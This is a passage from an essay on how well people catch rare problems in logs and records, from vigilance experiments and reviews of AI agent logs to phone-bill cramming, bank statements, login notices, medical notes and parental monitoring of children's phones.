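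The threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and it returns to one to one if missing a bad entry does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. Laboratory participants usually have no such stake in avoiding misses. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. Someone whose own savings are at risk may therefore do better than a student earning course credit, provided they have the savings in mind while reading.

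Some misses could also come from pressing the wrong button. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, the effect disappeared. Other researchers also allowed corrections but still found the effect, and Mitroff later reported it too.

### Trained inspectors

Training doesn't remove the problem. Peltier and Becker cite miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for airport screeners. The airport figure comes from undercover tests in which people tried to get items past the screeners, so it reflects concealment as well as attention.

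Factory inspection gives a more ordinary benchmark. Judi See, who led the 1995 meta-analysis, reviewed the research for Sandia National Laboratories in 2012 and gave 20 to 30 percent as the typical error rate. She later tested 82 inspectors in the US nuclear weapons programme on precision parts. They rejected 85 percent of the defective parts, but also 35 percent of the good ones. These inspectors had training, a list of defects and the part in front of them. The hit rate of one half used earlier for an untrained log reader may be a little pessimistic, but a rate much above 80 percent would need an explanation. A false alarm rate of 1 percent looks optimistic compared with the inspectors' 35 percent.

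People vary widely in how well they find rare targets. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment with 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. Among their own students, they accounted for more than half of the variation with a few short tests, including tests of visual memory and attention. They suggest that employers use such tests to choose screeners, but this is little help when the overseer is simply whoever owns the agent.

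### Emails, galaxies and logs

A log reader has advantages over Mackworth's participants. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a screening image remains until the expert moves on. A log also remains, so the reader can pause, search for a word or reread an earlier entry. But participants in a search experiment know what the target looks like, while a log reader often has to work out what would count as a bad entry. A line can be wrong solely because of something forty lines earlier.

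Email is closer to a log than an X-ray is. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people do simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. Each person at that rate saw only three attacks, so individual scores are weak evidence, but accuracy also fell in a regular pattern as attacks became rarer. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people get worse at catching the remaining attacks as software removes more of them.

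The software can still be worth having. If it cut the attacks that reach people from 60 to 3, and the share that people missed rose from 10 to 40 percent, successful attacks would fall from six to about one.

People misjudge many emails even when phishing is common. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants labelled 25.3 percent of phishing emails legitimate and 11.2 percent of legitimate emails phishing. The overall accuracy of 82.1 percent implies that nearly half of the emails they judged were phishing. If the same error rates held in an inbox where one email in a hundred was phishing, only about 6 percent of the emails labelled phishing would actually be phishing, and the low-prevalence effect would probably reduce the share of phishing emails that people caught.

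Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found the opposite of the usual effect when they studied people who classify the cases that an AI system passes on because it is unsure. They asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth, without telling them whether their answers were right. When the two kinds were equally common, people recognised 72 percent of the smooth galaxies. When 90 percent were smooth, they recognised only 62 percent of the smooth galaxies but 86 percent of the rare non-smooth ones. If the non-smooth galaxies had been the problems to find, these people would have caught most of them but raised false alarms on 38 percent of the normal cases.

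Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and grew suspicious when they kept giving the same answer. In the lopsided groups, people who changed their answer after a longer run were more likely to be wrong. The analysis was exploratory, and classifying galaxies isn't the same as searching for a hidden object. Accuracy didn't decline over the 150 pictures, so fatigue can't explain the result.

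When targets are rare, people may miss more of them, which is called the low-prevalence effect, or they may count more borderline cases as targets, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. Cox's experiment examines whether feedback determines which effect occurs. This matters for log review because most readers never learn what they missed. They may start to see problems in harmless entries if they expect to find some, or pass over real problems if they expect none. The low-prevalence effect has much more evidence behind it, but not every untrained reader will necessarily flag too little.

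Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that the effect is also a problem for AI development, because people who label rare events such as fraud miss too many of them and models can then learn from the mistaken labels.

### Trying to raise the hit rate

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes to the task, in experiments that Peltier and Becker summarise. Neither having people search in pairs nor forcing them to answer more slowly raised detection of rare targets. Slow searchers are more accurate, but apparently making people wait doesn't make them search more carefully. Kunar and colleagues split each display into two halves, which didn't raise detection either.

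Only short bursts of trials with feedback and many targets helped. They raised the hit rate on the rare targets that followed, but also the false alarm rate, so people had probably become more willing to report a target without getting better at telling targets from non-targets. Another team got the same result by falsely telling participants they had missed a target after a fifth of their correct "no target" answers.

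For a log reader, a burst might mean practising on ten traces with known errors before starting on the real one. Suppose this raised the hit rate from 50 to 70 percent and the false alarm rate from 1 to 3 percent. In a log with one bad entry in 2,000, the share of flags that are correct would fall from one in 41 to about one in 87. The extra false alarms could be worth accepting for large payments, where each takes a minute to clear up, but reviewing the whole log this way would mean investigating 60 harmless entries.

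Adding a second reader is more promising in theory. If two people each recognise half of the bad entries and their misses are independent, together they recognise 75 percent, but reading time doubles and false alarms nearly double. The failure of paired searchers is a reason to doubt that independence, since two people may well overlook the same thing. If nobody has time to read the whole log, the second person should usually read different entries. On the same assumptions, two people who each read the same 160 of 2,000 entries have a 6 percent chance of finding a particular bad one, compared with 8 percent if they read different entries. Reading twice makes sense for the short list of entries that could involve real damage.

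Airports also use software that inserts the image of a weapon into an X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. This keeps targets from becoming too rare and gives screeners feedback they otherwise lack. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested the idea in simulated breast screening and found that inserted test cases gave no better sensitivity than screening everything twice.

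Someone has to write the planted entries, and they take up reading time. If 16 of the 160 entries that someone reads in ten minutes are fakes, the reader covers 7.2 percent of the real log instead of 8 percent. In return, the reader learns their hit rate, which log readers normally have to guess. The formulas for interpreting a clean sample require this rate. After six days and 96 fakes, the reader would know it to within about ten percentage points. The figure would apply to real problems only if the fakes were equally hard to spot.

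*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports the most encouraging result. People picked the item most similar to a target on every display, whether or not a target was there. This greatly reduced the effect in three experiments with about 40 adults each, and needed no training. A log reader could likewise choose the most suspicious entry on each page, instead of asking whether anything on the page is wrong. This would require at least one closer look per page, and whether it works for text is an open question.

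### Checking a system that is usually right

The people in these experiments were searching for targets themselves. Someone reviewing an agent's log is checking another system's work, which is usually correct, so they have a further reason to look less hard. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it has been reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review of the research that it appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. After-the-fact review nearly always competes with other tasks, because people let the agent work alone so that they can do those tasks.

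Checking less can be a sensible use of time. If a system has been right 500 times, a careful look at its next piece of work will probably find nothing. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an article from the Wharton business school's Knowledge at Wharton, argues that as AI errors become rarer, it costs employers more to keep reviewers motivated to look for them.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The researchers then had 36 people complete six programming tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed them but contained a hidden defect. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functionality. They resolved 28 of 71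 hidden defects, or 39 percent, even though two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not resolve the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

A visible failure seemed to make people more attentive, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defect was in the task immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the lower figure, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, although the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty. Overall, people did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure than before one.

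Feedback may help people reviewing an agent, as it helped Mackworth's participants. Dissanayake and colleagues showed people their results after the first three tasks. The share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice could account for some of the improvement.

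## How often people spot problems in their own bills, accounts and medical records

In the survey that US regulators quote most often, only about one in twenty customers knew about charges that a company had been adding to their phone bills, nearly always without permission. Awareness was this low even though people checking their own bills should find the job easier than the laboratory participants did, since they know what they bought, have their own money at stake and can take their time. People seem to do better with bank and card accounts, although those figures are easy to misread.

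### One customer in twenty

In the 1990s US phone companies opened their bills to other businesses. A firm selling voicemail or a web listing could add a charge to a customer's monthly bill using only the customer's phone number. Dishonest firms billed people who had bought nothing, a practice that became known as cramming. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *Unauthorized Charges on Telephone Bills* (2011) puts the number of third-party charges at about 300 million a year, worth more than $2 billion, or roughly $7 each. Committee staff spoke to more than 500 people and business owners with such charges on their bills, and none had authorised them.

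Regulators first relied on voluntary guidelines and a 1999 rule that phone bills must describe each charge and name the company behind it. Customers were expected to catch any remaining problems by reading their bills. A federal judge, in an opinion included in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 112-171*, objected that this approach rested on the "dubious assumption that consumers scrutinize their phone bills every month".

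Inc21 sold online business directories and internet faxing. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Inc21.com Corporation et al*, the judge, William Alsup (2010), found that the company and its affiliates had taken more than $37 million in unauthorised payments through phone bills in about five years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, hired an expert, Howard Marylander, to survey the customers. Interviewers phoned 1,087 of them. About 97 percent said they had never agreed to buy the product, and only 5 percent, or about 54 people, knew that the charges had appeared on their phone bills.

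This tests two of the five steps together, opening the bill and noticing the charge, so it can't distinguish a customer who never looked from one who looked and saw nothing odd. The share who ever noticed could also be higher than 5 percent, because the other 95 percent included people who didn't remember or declined to answer. Inc21 also billed branches of Starbucks and McDonald's, where the person who answers the phone may never see the bill. The list of customers may also have left out people who had noticed the charge and cancelled, which would make the measured share too low.

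Two federal agencies have since repeated the 5 percent figure, which comes from a single survey of one company's customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, used it in its infographic *Cramming* to say that only one victim in 20 may be aware of the charges. The infographic's estimate that 15 to 20 million households receive crammed charges each year also draws on Marylander's survey. *Reply Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* attributes the 5 percent to "court-accepted surveys", but the only case it cites is Inc21.

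The FCC's infographic also describes an investigation in which only 20 of 17,384 billed consumers had used the service they were paying for. In another case, 22 of 18,571 had. These figures suggest that bad charges were very common. People sometimes cite them alongside the one in twenty, but they don't measure any of the five steps or show how many customers had spotted the charge.

### Two surveys from Vermont

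In *Testimony of Vermont Attorney General William H. Sorrell*, Sorrell (2014) told a Senate committee that 27.4 percent of consumers in one investigation had noticed the charge on their landline bills within three months. If the chance of noticing were the same every month, it would be about 10 percent a month, because 1 − 0.9³ is about 0.27. By comparison, the ten-minute reader in the earlier example had a 4 percent chance of finding a given bad entry. At 10 percent a month, a customer would pay about ten times on average before noticing, and 28 percent would still be paying without noticing after a year. But some people read every bill and others never do, so those who missed the first three charges probably had a lower chance of noticing the fourth.

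The attorney general's office then looked at mobile phone bills, with a survey that Jane Kolodinsky of the University of Vermont conducted. The office mailed questions to 2,400 people who had third-party charges on their bills in August or September 2012, and 802 replied. About 60 percent said that nobody in the household had authorised the charges, and nearly 80 percent hadn't known that other companies could bill them through their phone. Kate Whelley McCabe, an assistant attorney general, presented these results at an FTC roundtable (FTC, 2013). The FTC's staff report *Mobile Cramming* (2014) adds that over 55 percent were unaware of the charges until the survey.

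The 55 percent is a share of everyone who replied, including people who had authorised their charges. If all of those people remembered doing so, the unaware 55 percent all came from the 60 percent with unauthorised charges, and only about one victim in twelve had noticed. If some had forgotten a purchase, such as a ringtone, more than one victim in twelve had noticed. We can't tell which is true from the published percentages, but they are compatible with a figure close to Marylander's.

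CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, rejected the survey, and an expert working for the four largest carriers concluded that it was not a valid or reliable measure of the problem. Two-thirds of the people contacted didn't reply, and people who have just found a charge they don't recognise have more reason to return the form than people who bought a ringtone on purpose. Sorrell's testimony makes this worse by applying the 60 percent to all 2,400 people's bills to estimate their losses. But the FTC's staff pointed out that the carriers had their own data on unauthorised charges and never offered an estimate.

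Most people hadn't noticed the charge before the survey arrived, but once someone pointed to the line on the bill, they seem to have had little trouble judging it from what they already knew. In an earlier round of interviews by the same office, 73 percent said they would have had no reason to buy the service, including one person who received stock alerts but owned no stocks.

### Small amounts and vague names

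When investigators searched Inc21's offices, they found a page of advice in the owner's drawer. It recommended charging no more than $29.95 a month, because a typical small firm would assume the charge was part of its phone costs and not check it for five months. The owner said a competitor had sent the page and he had never read it. Alsup's order allows a rough check of this advice, because it gives the price of each Inc21 product and the share of customers who knew about the charge.

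| Product | Monthly price | Customers interviewed | Aware of the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoFaxer | $12.95 | 86 | 3.5% |
| MetroYP | $29.99 | 300 | 2.7% |
| GlobalYP | $34.99 | 300 | 5.7% |
| NetOpus | $34.99 | 201 | 7.5% |
| JumPage | $39.99 | 200 | 5.5% |

When the products are grouped by price, about 3 percent of customers knew about the two cheaper ones and about 6 percent knew about the three more expensive ones. MetroYP, GlobalYP and NetOpus were the same directory under different names, so the product can't explain the difference in awareness among those three. But only 54 people in the survey were aware of any of the products, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Price may affect whether people notice a charge, but almost nobody noticed even at $40 a month.

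The names of the charges made problems harder to spot. The FCC lists "service fee", "voicemail", "mail server" and "calling plan" among the labels that appeared on bills, and Sorrell's testimony mentions companies called "General Texting" and "Premium SMS". A customer who reads "voicemail" on a phone bill will probably take it for part of the phone service, especially if they don't know that other companies can bill them there, and so will misjudge the charge despite having read the entry.

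Other customers would have had to read many pages to find the charge. FTC staff describe a $9.99 charge on page 18 of one customer's bill and another on page 123 of an online bill. The FTC also alleged that T-Mobile's online summary combined third-party charges with its own under "Use Charges". Customers who pay automatically may not look at their bill, and some prepaid customers don't receive a bill to check.

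Sending customers a separate notice of charges has a poor record as a remedy. Inc21 mailed new customers a welcome letter saying that billing would begin unless they cancelled within 15 days. Some people sent the letter back with a note asking to cancel, but many customers never received it, and the company billed them anyway. For a decade, Vermont required landline vendors to notify customers by mail of any third-party charge, and McCabe told the FTC's roundtable that this did not stop cramming. Mobile customers of a company called Wise Media received text messages suggesting that they had subscribed to horoscopes or flirting tips. Many took the texts for spam, according to a report in the Durango Herald, and were charged $9.99 a month.

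### Complaining and getting the money back

Someone who notices a false charge still has to get it removed. Inc21's customer service manager estimated that the company received 90 complaints a week about unauthorised billing. The company billed around 20,000 customers a month for GlobalYP alone, so even if every complaint had been about GlobalYP, only about 2 percent of its customers would have complained in a given month. Some of the others may have tried to complain, since a former systems administrator testified that phones rang all over the office and nobody answered them.

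Inc21 kept recordings of customers supposedly agreeing to the purchase, and its staff used the convincing ones to refuse full refunds to customers who got through. Many of the recordings were fakes that call centres had assembled from answers to other questions. In those cases the first of the five steps had failed, because the log described an agreement that never took place.

Inc21 paid outside firms to check these recordings. In January 2010, while the FTC's case was under way, it asked one of them to listen again to 10,434 recordings that had already passed. The firm failed 4,616 of them, or 44 percent. Alsup noted that nobody had explained how those recordings passed the first time. The firm may have applied stricter rules because of the case, but the result gives little reason to trust a reviewer whose client profits when recordings pass.

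Refunds give a rough idea of how often people catch and dispute wrong charges, because a customer who gets one has usually opened the bill, noticed the charge, judged it wrong and acted. In California, mobile carriers refunded about 12 to 13 percent of third-party charges in a typical month of 2011 and 2012. If 60 percent of charges were unauthorised, as a disputed survey found in Vermont, and every refund went to someone with an unauthorised charge, customers recovered about one such charge in five. This estimate assumes that the survey was accurate and that its result applies to California. Carriers say they sometimes refund purchases that someone else in the household had authorised, which would make the true share lower.

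A refund often doesn't cover the whole loss. FTC staff reported that many customers complained that carriers refused to repay more than two months of charges. Under that limit, a customer who noticed a $9.99 monthly charge after ten months, the average wait implied by the Vermont landline figure, would have paid about $100 and would get about $20 back. In the Inc21 case, Alsup ordered restitution of almost $38 million, and by 2013 the FTC had returned about $5.4 million to more than 139,000 people.

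Very few victims complain to the government. California's carriers granted at least 160,000 refunds a month, while the state regulator never received more than ten cramming complaints in a month. The refunds suggest that cramming was a significant concern for consumers, although CTIA argued from the complaint figures that it was not. Even the refund count leaves out everyone who never noticed the charges. Anyone who judges how well a system works by counting user complaints could similarly underestimate its problems.

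Large organisations found more unauthorised charges when they paid someone to look for them. The Senate committee's staff reported that an auditor saved the US Postal Service almost $550,000 in such charges. But a national retail chain that had $550,000 of them over a decade estimated that it had spent $400,000 fighting them.

Vermont eventually banned most third-party charges on landline bills. In roughly the first two years of the ban, the attorney general's office received at most two complaints about new charges. Complaints are a weak measure, as McCabe argued, but a ban doesn't depend on customers checking their bills.

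### Bank and card accounts

For bank and card accounts, the best-known figures come from a US government survey that counts any unauthorised use of an existing account as identity theft. *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023) estimates that 23.9 million people, or 9 percent of US residents aged 16 or over, were victims within a year. The survey asked victims how they discovered the most recent incident.

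| How the victim found out | All victims | Existing account misused | Other identity theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial institution contacted them | 24.6% | 26.8% | 4.4% |
| Noticed fraudulent charges | 19.4% | 21.4% | 1.4% |
| Another company or agency notified them | 11.3% | 7.2% | 47.6% |
| Noticed missing money | 9.0% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| Family or friends told them | 7.9% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| Credit report or monitoring service | 1.6% | 1.3% | 4.8% |

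Fraudulent charges and missing money together account for 28.4 percent of discovered cases, or about 6.8 million people. In these cases the victim opened a record or checked a balance, noticed something and judged it to be wrong. The percentage doesn't cover all fraud, because people who never found out about a fraud couldn't report it to the survey. Nobody knows how many cases went undiscovered, but if there were another 50 for every 100 that came to light, account holders would have caught 19 percent of the total.

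The 24.6 percent figure can also make account holders seem worse at spotting problems than they are. A bank's software can check a payment within seconds and contact the customer before they have a chance to find it on a statement. Some of those customers would have noticed the payment themselves a week later, so the figure shows how often the bank found the problem first, not how often the customer would have missed it.

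The survey also counts stolen email and social media accounts, which have no charges to notice. About 3.9 million victims had only this kind of account misused. If none of them learned of it through charges or missing money, those two signs led to discovery in about 38 percent of the remaining cases involving existing accounts, and banks' warnings did in about 33 percent. So customers discover misuse of existing financial accounts themselves roughly as often as their banks alert them to it.

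By contrast, when a thief opened a new account in someone else's name or used their details to claim benefits, only 1.4 percent of victims noticed fraudulent charges, and nearly half heard from a company or agency. The statements for such an account may go to the thief, so the victim has nothing to read. Checking every line of their own bank statement doesn't protect people against this kind of fraud.

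Account holders also have a clear next step when they find a problem. About two-thirds of all identity theft victims contacted a bank or card company, and 56 percent spent a day or less resolving the financial and credit problems that followed. US law has limited cardholders' liability for unauthorised charges since 1974 and given them a right to dispute errors. The Senate committee's staff pointed out that phone customers had no such protection. People who expect to get their money back have more reason to look for false charges, although the survey didn't test this.

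### Login notices

Many online services email users when someone signs in to their account from an unfamiliar place or device. The email gives the location, time and device, and includes a request to secure the account if the user doesn't recognise the login. It is in effect a one-entry log, sent to the person who knows whether the entry is right.

Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, tested login notification emails with 229 participants. Some received a notice about their own login, and others received one about a login they hadn't made. Participants generally recognised their own logins, but only 22 percent of those who should have changed their password did so.

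The experiment measures everything from opening the email to acting on it. There is only one entry, so nobody could have overlooked it in a long list. But a person can ignore the email, assume the location is a technical error, or decide to deal with it later and forget. If three steps each succeeded 60 percent of the time, the overall success rate would be about 22 percent.

People may take more care with their main email or bank account than with an account they used for a study, so 22 percent could be too low for those accounts. Most everyday notices, though, are probably about the user's own new phone or a trip abroad, and a user who has dismissed twenty harmless notices has some reason to dismiss the next one.

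### Medical notes and access lists

Patients in many US health systems can read their doctors' visit notes. Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, surveyed patients of three such systems. Among 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the past year, 21 percent reported finding a mistake. Of those, 42 percent considered it serious, or about 9 percent of all readers. The very serious mistakes included wrong diagnoses, errors in the medical history or medication list, and notes about a different patient.

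All of these people had opened a note, so the study covers the third and fourth steps, noticing and judging. They were reading about themselves in full sentences, unlike the readers of phone bills. Patients may not understand a test result, but they know which knee hurts and whether the doctor examined it. They can therefore catch errors that a trained auditor without access to the patient would miss, such as a plausible description of an examination that never happened.

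The researchers had no independent count of the mistakes in the notes, so the 21 percent doesn't measure how often patients spot a mistake when there is one. If every report was correct and half of the readers had received a note with a mistake, 42 percent of that half found at least one, compared with 21 percent if every reader had received such a note. Some reports may have been false alarms, for instance when a patient disagreed with a correct diagnosis. Only about a fifth of the patients invited took part, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond.

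Hospitals also keep a log of who has opened each patient's file, but patients rarely ask for this kind of record. US privacy rules entitle them to a list of certain disclosures of their records to outsiders. When the Department of Health and Human Services proposed widening this right in 2011, it noted that many healthcare organisations had received few requests or none. Patients who don't request the list can't use it to spot improper disclosures.

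A patient who did get the full access log would find it harder to check than a visit note, because most of the names would be strangers'. They would recognise a former partner or a neighbour who works at the hospital, and would be right to be suspicious. But they could not tell whether an unfamiliar nurse opened the file to treat them or out of curiosity. The hospital, which can also audit its staff, at least knows who was on duty and on which ward.

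### Short, familiar and easy to act on

None of these studies changed one feature of a record while keeping the others the same, so they can't show how much each feature helps people spot problems. A bank statement has several advantages over a phone bill with unauthorised charges. Most of its lines refer to something the reader did, the shop usually has a recognisable name, and the bank will often reverse a false charge. Any of these could explain why more people seem to catch fraud on bank statements.

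The comparisons rule out some simple explanations. A login notice is about as short as a log can be, and most people still failed to act on it. Patients reading their visit notes had much more text to read than the phone customers did, but one in five found something wrong, so length alone doesn't make reading useless. Personal knowledge isn't enough either. The Vermont customers knew they hadn't ordered stock alerts, but this helped them only after someone had directed them to the right line. People who have to find the line themselves do best when it looks out of place, because the amount is large or the name is strange, so fraudsters who understand this use small amounts and ordinary names.

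An agent's mistakes can look just as ordinary, even though nobody intends them to. The person who sent an agent to buy cat food will eventually see the results on a card statement. The streaming company's charge should stand out, because they believe they cancelled the trial. The second $34 payment to the pet shop is easier to miss, since the shop and the amount both match something they ordered. They would be much more likely to notice it if the statement labelled it "monthly delivery, second payment".

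## What parents learn from monitoring their children online

A parent looking through a child's phone has less context than someone checking their own bank statement. The parent often doesn't know who the friends are or which insults are jokes, and the child may be trying to hide some of the activity. Monitoring also depends on parents choosing to look, and most don't use the tools that social media companies offer for this.

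### How many parents look

Evan Spiegel, the head of Snapchat's parent company, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to Family Center, which shows parents whom their child has been messaging but not the messages. Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States, so roughly 2 percent had a parent who could see this information. The Washington Post reported the same month that fewer than one in ten teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022, and that fewer than one in ten of the parents using it had adjusted their child's settings. Together, these figures mean that under 1 percent of teenagers on Instagram had a parent who used supervision and had adjusted a setting. Other parents may have looked at what the tool showed without changing any settings.

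Surveys give higher figures, partly because they cover many kinds of tool at once. Spark & Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls* cites a Family Online Safety Institute survey in which almost half of parents weren't using the parental controls available to them. In *Parents, Teens and Digital Monitoring* (2016), the Pew Research Center found that 39 percent of American parents used software to block, filter or monitor a teenager's online activities, but only 16 percent did so on the teenager's phone.

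Many more parents looked without any special software. In the same Pew survey, 61 percent had checked which websites their teenager visited, and 48 percent had gone through the teenager's call records or messages. But Pew asked only whether parents had ever done this. A parent who looked once, two years ago, counts the same as one who looks every night, so the survey doesn't measure how much of a teenager's messaging parents read.

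### Most of what parents know comes from the child

Psychologists long advised parents to monitor teenagers, because teenagers get into less trouble when their parents know where they are and whom they are with. In *Parental Monitoring: A Reinterpretation* (2000), Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr pointed out that most of the studies behind this advice had measured how much parents knew and called it monitoring, without checking how the parents had found out.

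Stattin and Kerr surveyed 703 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. They asked how much the parents knew about the child's friends, free time and spending. They also asked about three possible sources of this knowledge: the child volunteering information, the parents asking questions, and rules requiring the child to say where they were going. Parents knew most when the child talked freely. The child's openness also explained more of the link between parents' knowledge and good behaviour than the parents' questions and rules did.

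Fletcher, Steinberg and Williams-Wheeler replied in 2004, using data on American high-school students, that parental control did matter, partly because parents who exercised more of it knew more. Other critics added that openness partly results from parenting, since children tell more to parents who listen and don't overreact. The original study also collected data only once, so it could not show whether openness led to knowledge or the other way round. In 2010 Kerr, Stattin and Burk addressed this objection by following 938 Swedish seventh and eighth graders and their parents for two years. The children's openness predicted how much their parents knew later, but their parents' questions and rules did not.

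None of these studies involved software that copies messages. Parents who ask questions or set rules still depend on the child to answer honestly. A phone log removes that dependence, so in principle parents could use it to learn what a child would never volunteer.

### Monitored teenagers report more trouble

*A Matter of Control or Safety?* (Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 215 American parents, each paired with a child aged 13 to 17. When asked how often they used software to monitor their teenager's messages or the apps on the teenager's phone, 54 percent of parents said they did so at least rarely. Parents and teenagers also answered questions about harassment, sexual solicitation, leaks of personal information and exposure to explicit content over the past year.

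Teenagers who reported more victimisation were more likely to have parents who monitored them. Each additional point on a five-point victimisation scale doubled the odds of being monitored, which would raise the probability from the survey's average of 54 percent to about 70 percent. According to the paper's summary, more parental control was associated with more online risk.

This doesn't show that monitoring is harmful, since parents may start monitoring because a child is already in trouble. Suppose that 200 teenagers in 1,000 have had a bad experience online, and that 70 percent of their parents respond by installing monitoring software, compared with 50 percent of other parents. Of the 540 monitored teenagers, 140, or 26 percent, have had a bad experience, compared with 60 of the 460 unmonitored teenagers, or 13 percent. Monitored teenagers are twice as likely to have had a bad experience,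 even though the software has had no effect. If the software then halved the rate of further trouble among monitored teenagers, both groups would end up at 13 percent, and a survey taken at that point would show no difference between them even though the software had helped.

Ghosh and colleagues consider this direction of cause more likely, but allow that monitoring could also increase victimisation. In their survey, the link between parental control and victimisation also depended on the kind of control. Teenagers whose parents gave them little autonomy reported more victimisation, while those whose parents were strict and supervised them closely reported less.

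When the researchers used the parents' own estimates of how often bad things had happened to the child, the link with monitoring disappeared. If parents had been learning about trouble from the software, those who used it should have reported more trouble when their children did. This is only indirect evidence, because the two analyses differed in other ways. The survey also asked about monitoring of messages and installed apps, and such software may miss what happens inside a social media app. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these parents' software kept them well informed.

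Parents may monitor because of trouble, but they can only react to trouble they know about. They may have noticed something vaguer, such as a child who had become withdrawn or was having problems with friends. To find out what prompted the monitoring, researchers would have to follow families from before they install the software.

### When children resent being watched

About a fifth of the teenagers in that survey didn't know whether their parents monitored their phones. Teenagers who find out they are monitored often dislike it. In *Safety vs. Surveillance*, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues examined 29,272 reviews of online safety apps on Google's app store and identified 736 written by children, covering 37 apps. Seventy-six percent of the children's reviews gave the app one star out of five. Their average rating was 1.8 stars, compared with 3.7 for the remaining reviews, which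 presumably came mostly from parents.

Of the one- and two-star reviews, 35 percent objected to restrictions and 23 percent to the loss of privacy. Some children criticised their parents for installing an app instead of talking to them. A minority liked the apps, and 17 percent of the favourable reviews mentioned feeling safer. We can't conclude that three-quarters of monitored children hate the software, because people who write reviews tend to have strong opinions and a single app accounted for 29 percent of the sample. Many of the complaints were about blocked apps and time limits, and a parent could remove those restrictions and still read the log.

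Resentment matters because parents depend heavily on what children choose to tell them. Hawk and colleagues (2013) followed 497 Dutch teenagers and their parents for three years. When children felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents knew less about them a year later. For mothers, the children's growing secrecy helped explain the decline. The invasions studied were acts such as snooping through belongings, so monitoring software might have a different effect. But a parent who reads a child's messages could plausibly learn a few facts from the log and miss more because the child talks to them less.

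Suppose a child would normally tell a parent about 40 percent of serious problems, and a parent who reads the child's messages spots 20 percent of the rest. If the child stays as open as before, the parent learns of 52 percent of the problems. If the child discovers the monitoring and volunteers only 20 percent, the parent learns of 36 percent, which is less than without monitoring. With these numbers, monitoring increases the share of problems the parent learns about only if the child still volunteers more than 25 percent of them.

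Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone reviewed the research on parental controls in *Do Parental Control Tools Fulfil Family Expectations for Child Protection?* (2024). Some studies found that the tools protected children, while others found no benefit, or harm such as family conflict and lost trust. Mixed results are unsurprising, because the term "parental controls" covers everything from a bedtime for the tablet to copies of every message. Unlike a block on adult websites, a log can work only if the parent keeps checking it.

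### Whether an outsider can recognise harm

A parent who reads a child's messages still has to work out what they mean. "See you at the pool" looks friendly, but could be cruel if sent to a girl whose classmates have spent a week mocking her body. "I'm going to kill you" may be an affectionate reply to an embarrassing photo. The people in the conversation know the context, but it may not appear in the log.

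Kim and colleagues (2021), in *You Don't Know How I Feel*, compared two sets of judgments about bullying in 2,000 posts from an online peer-support platform. One set took the point of view of insiders, who were involved in what the posts described, and the other came from outside annotators. The researchers trained software on each set and applied it to a much larger collection of posts. The software trained on the insiders' view found a significantly larger share of the bullying posts and picked up indirect references to bullying that outsiders tend to overlook.

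This setting made the outsiders' task easier, because people who post on a support platform are writing for strangers and usually explain what happened. Friends who message each other in private don't need to explain, so the gap could well be larger for private messages.

Parents know their child's moods and may know some of the friends, which gives them context that even experienced paid moderators lack. But they often don't know which apps the child uses, and they can't judge a conversation on an app they have never heard of. Blackwell and colleagues found in 2016 that parents underestimated how much time their children spent on social media and how many kinds of app they used, and that some children hid their use of apps like Snapchat.

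In the 2018 survey, parents reported more online victimisation over the same year than their children did. Ghosh and colleagues note that there was no way to tell who was right. Parents may have counted things that hadn't bothered the child, or the teenagers may have left things out. About one teenager in eight said they had not completed the survey alone, and they would have had a reason to leave things out if a parent was in the room.

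### What parents see of chatbot conversations

A teenager's conversation with an AI chatbot should be easier for an outsider to understand than one with friends, because only one child is involved and a teenager who wants useful advice has to explain the situation. But it may also be more private. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist, surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state and found that over half used chatbots. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), he said they did so partly for reasons they would not share with parents or teachers.

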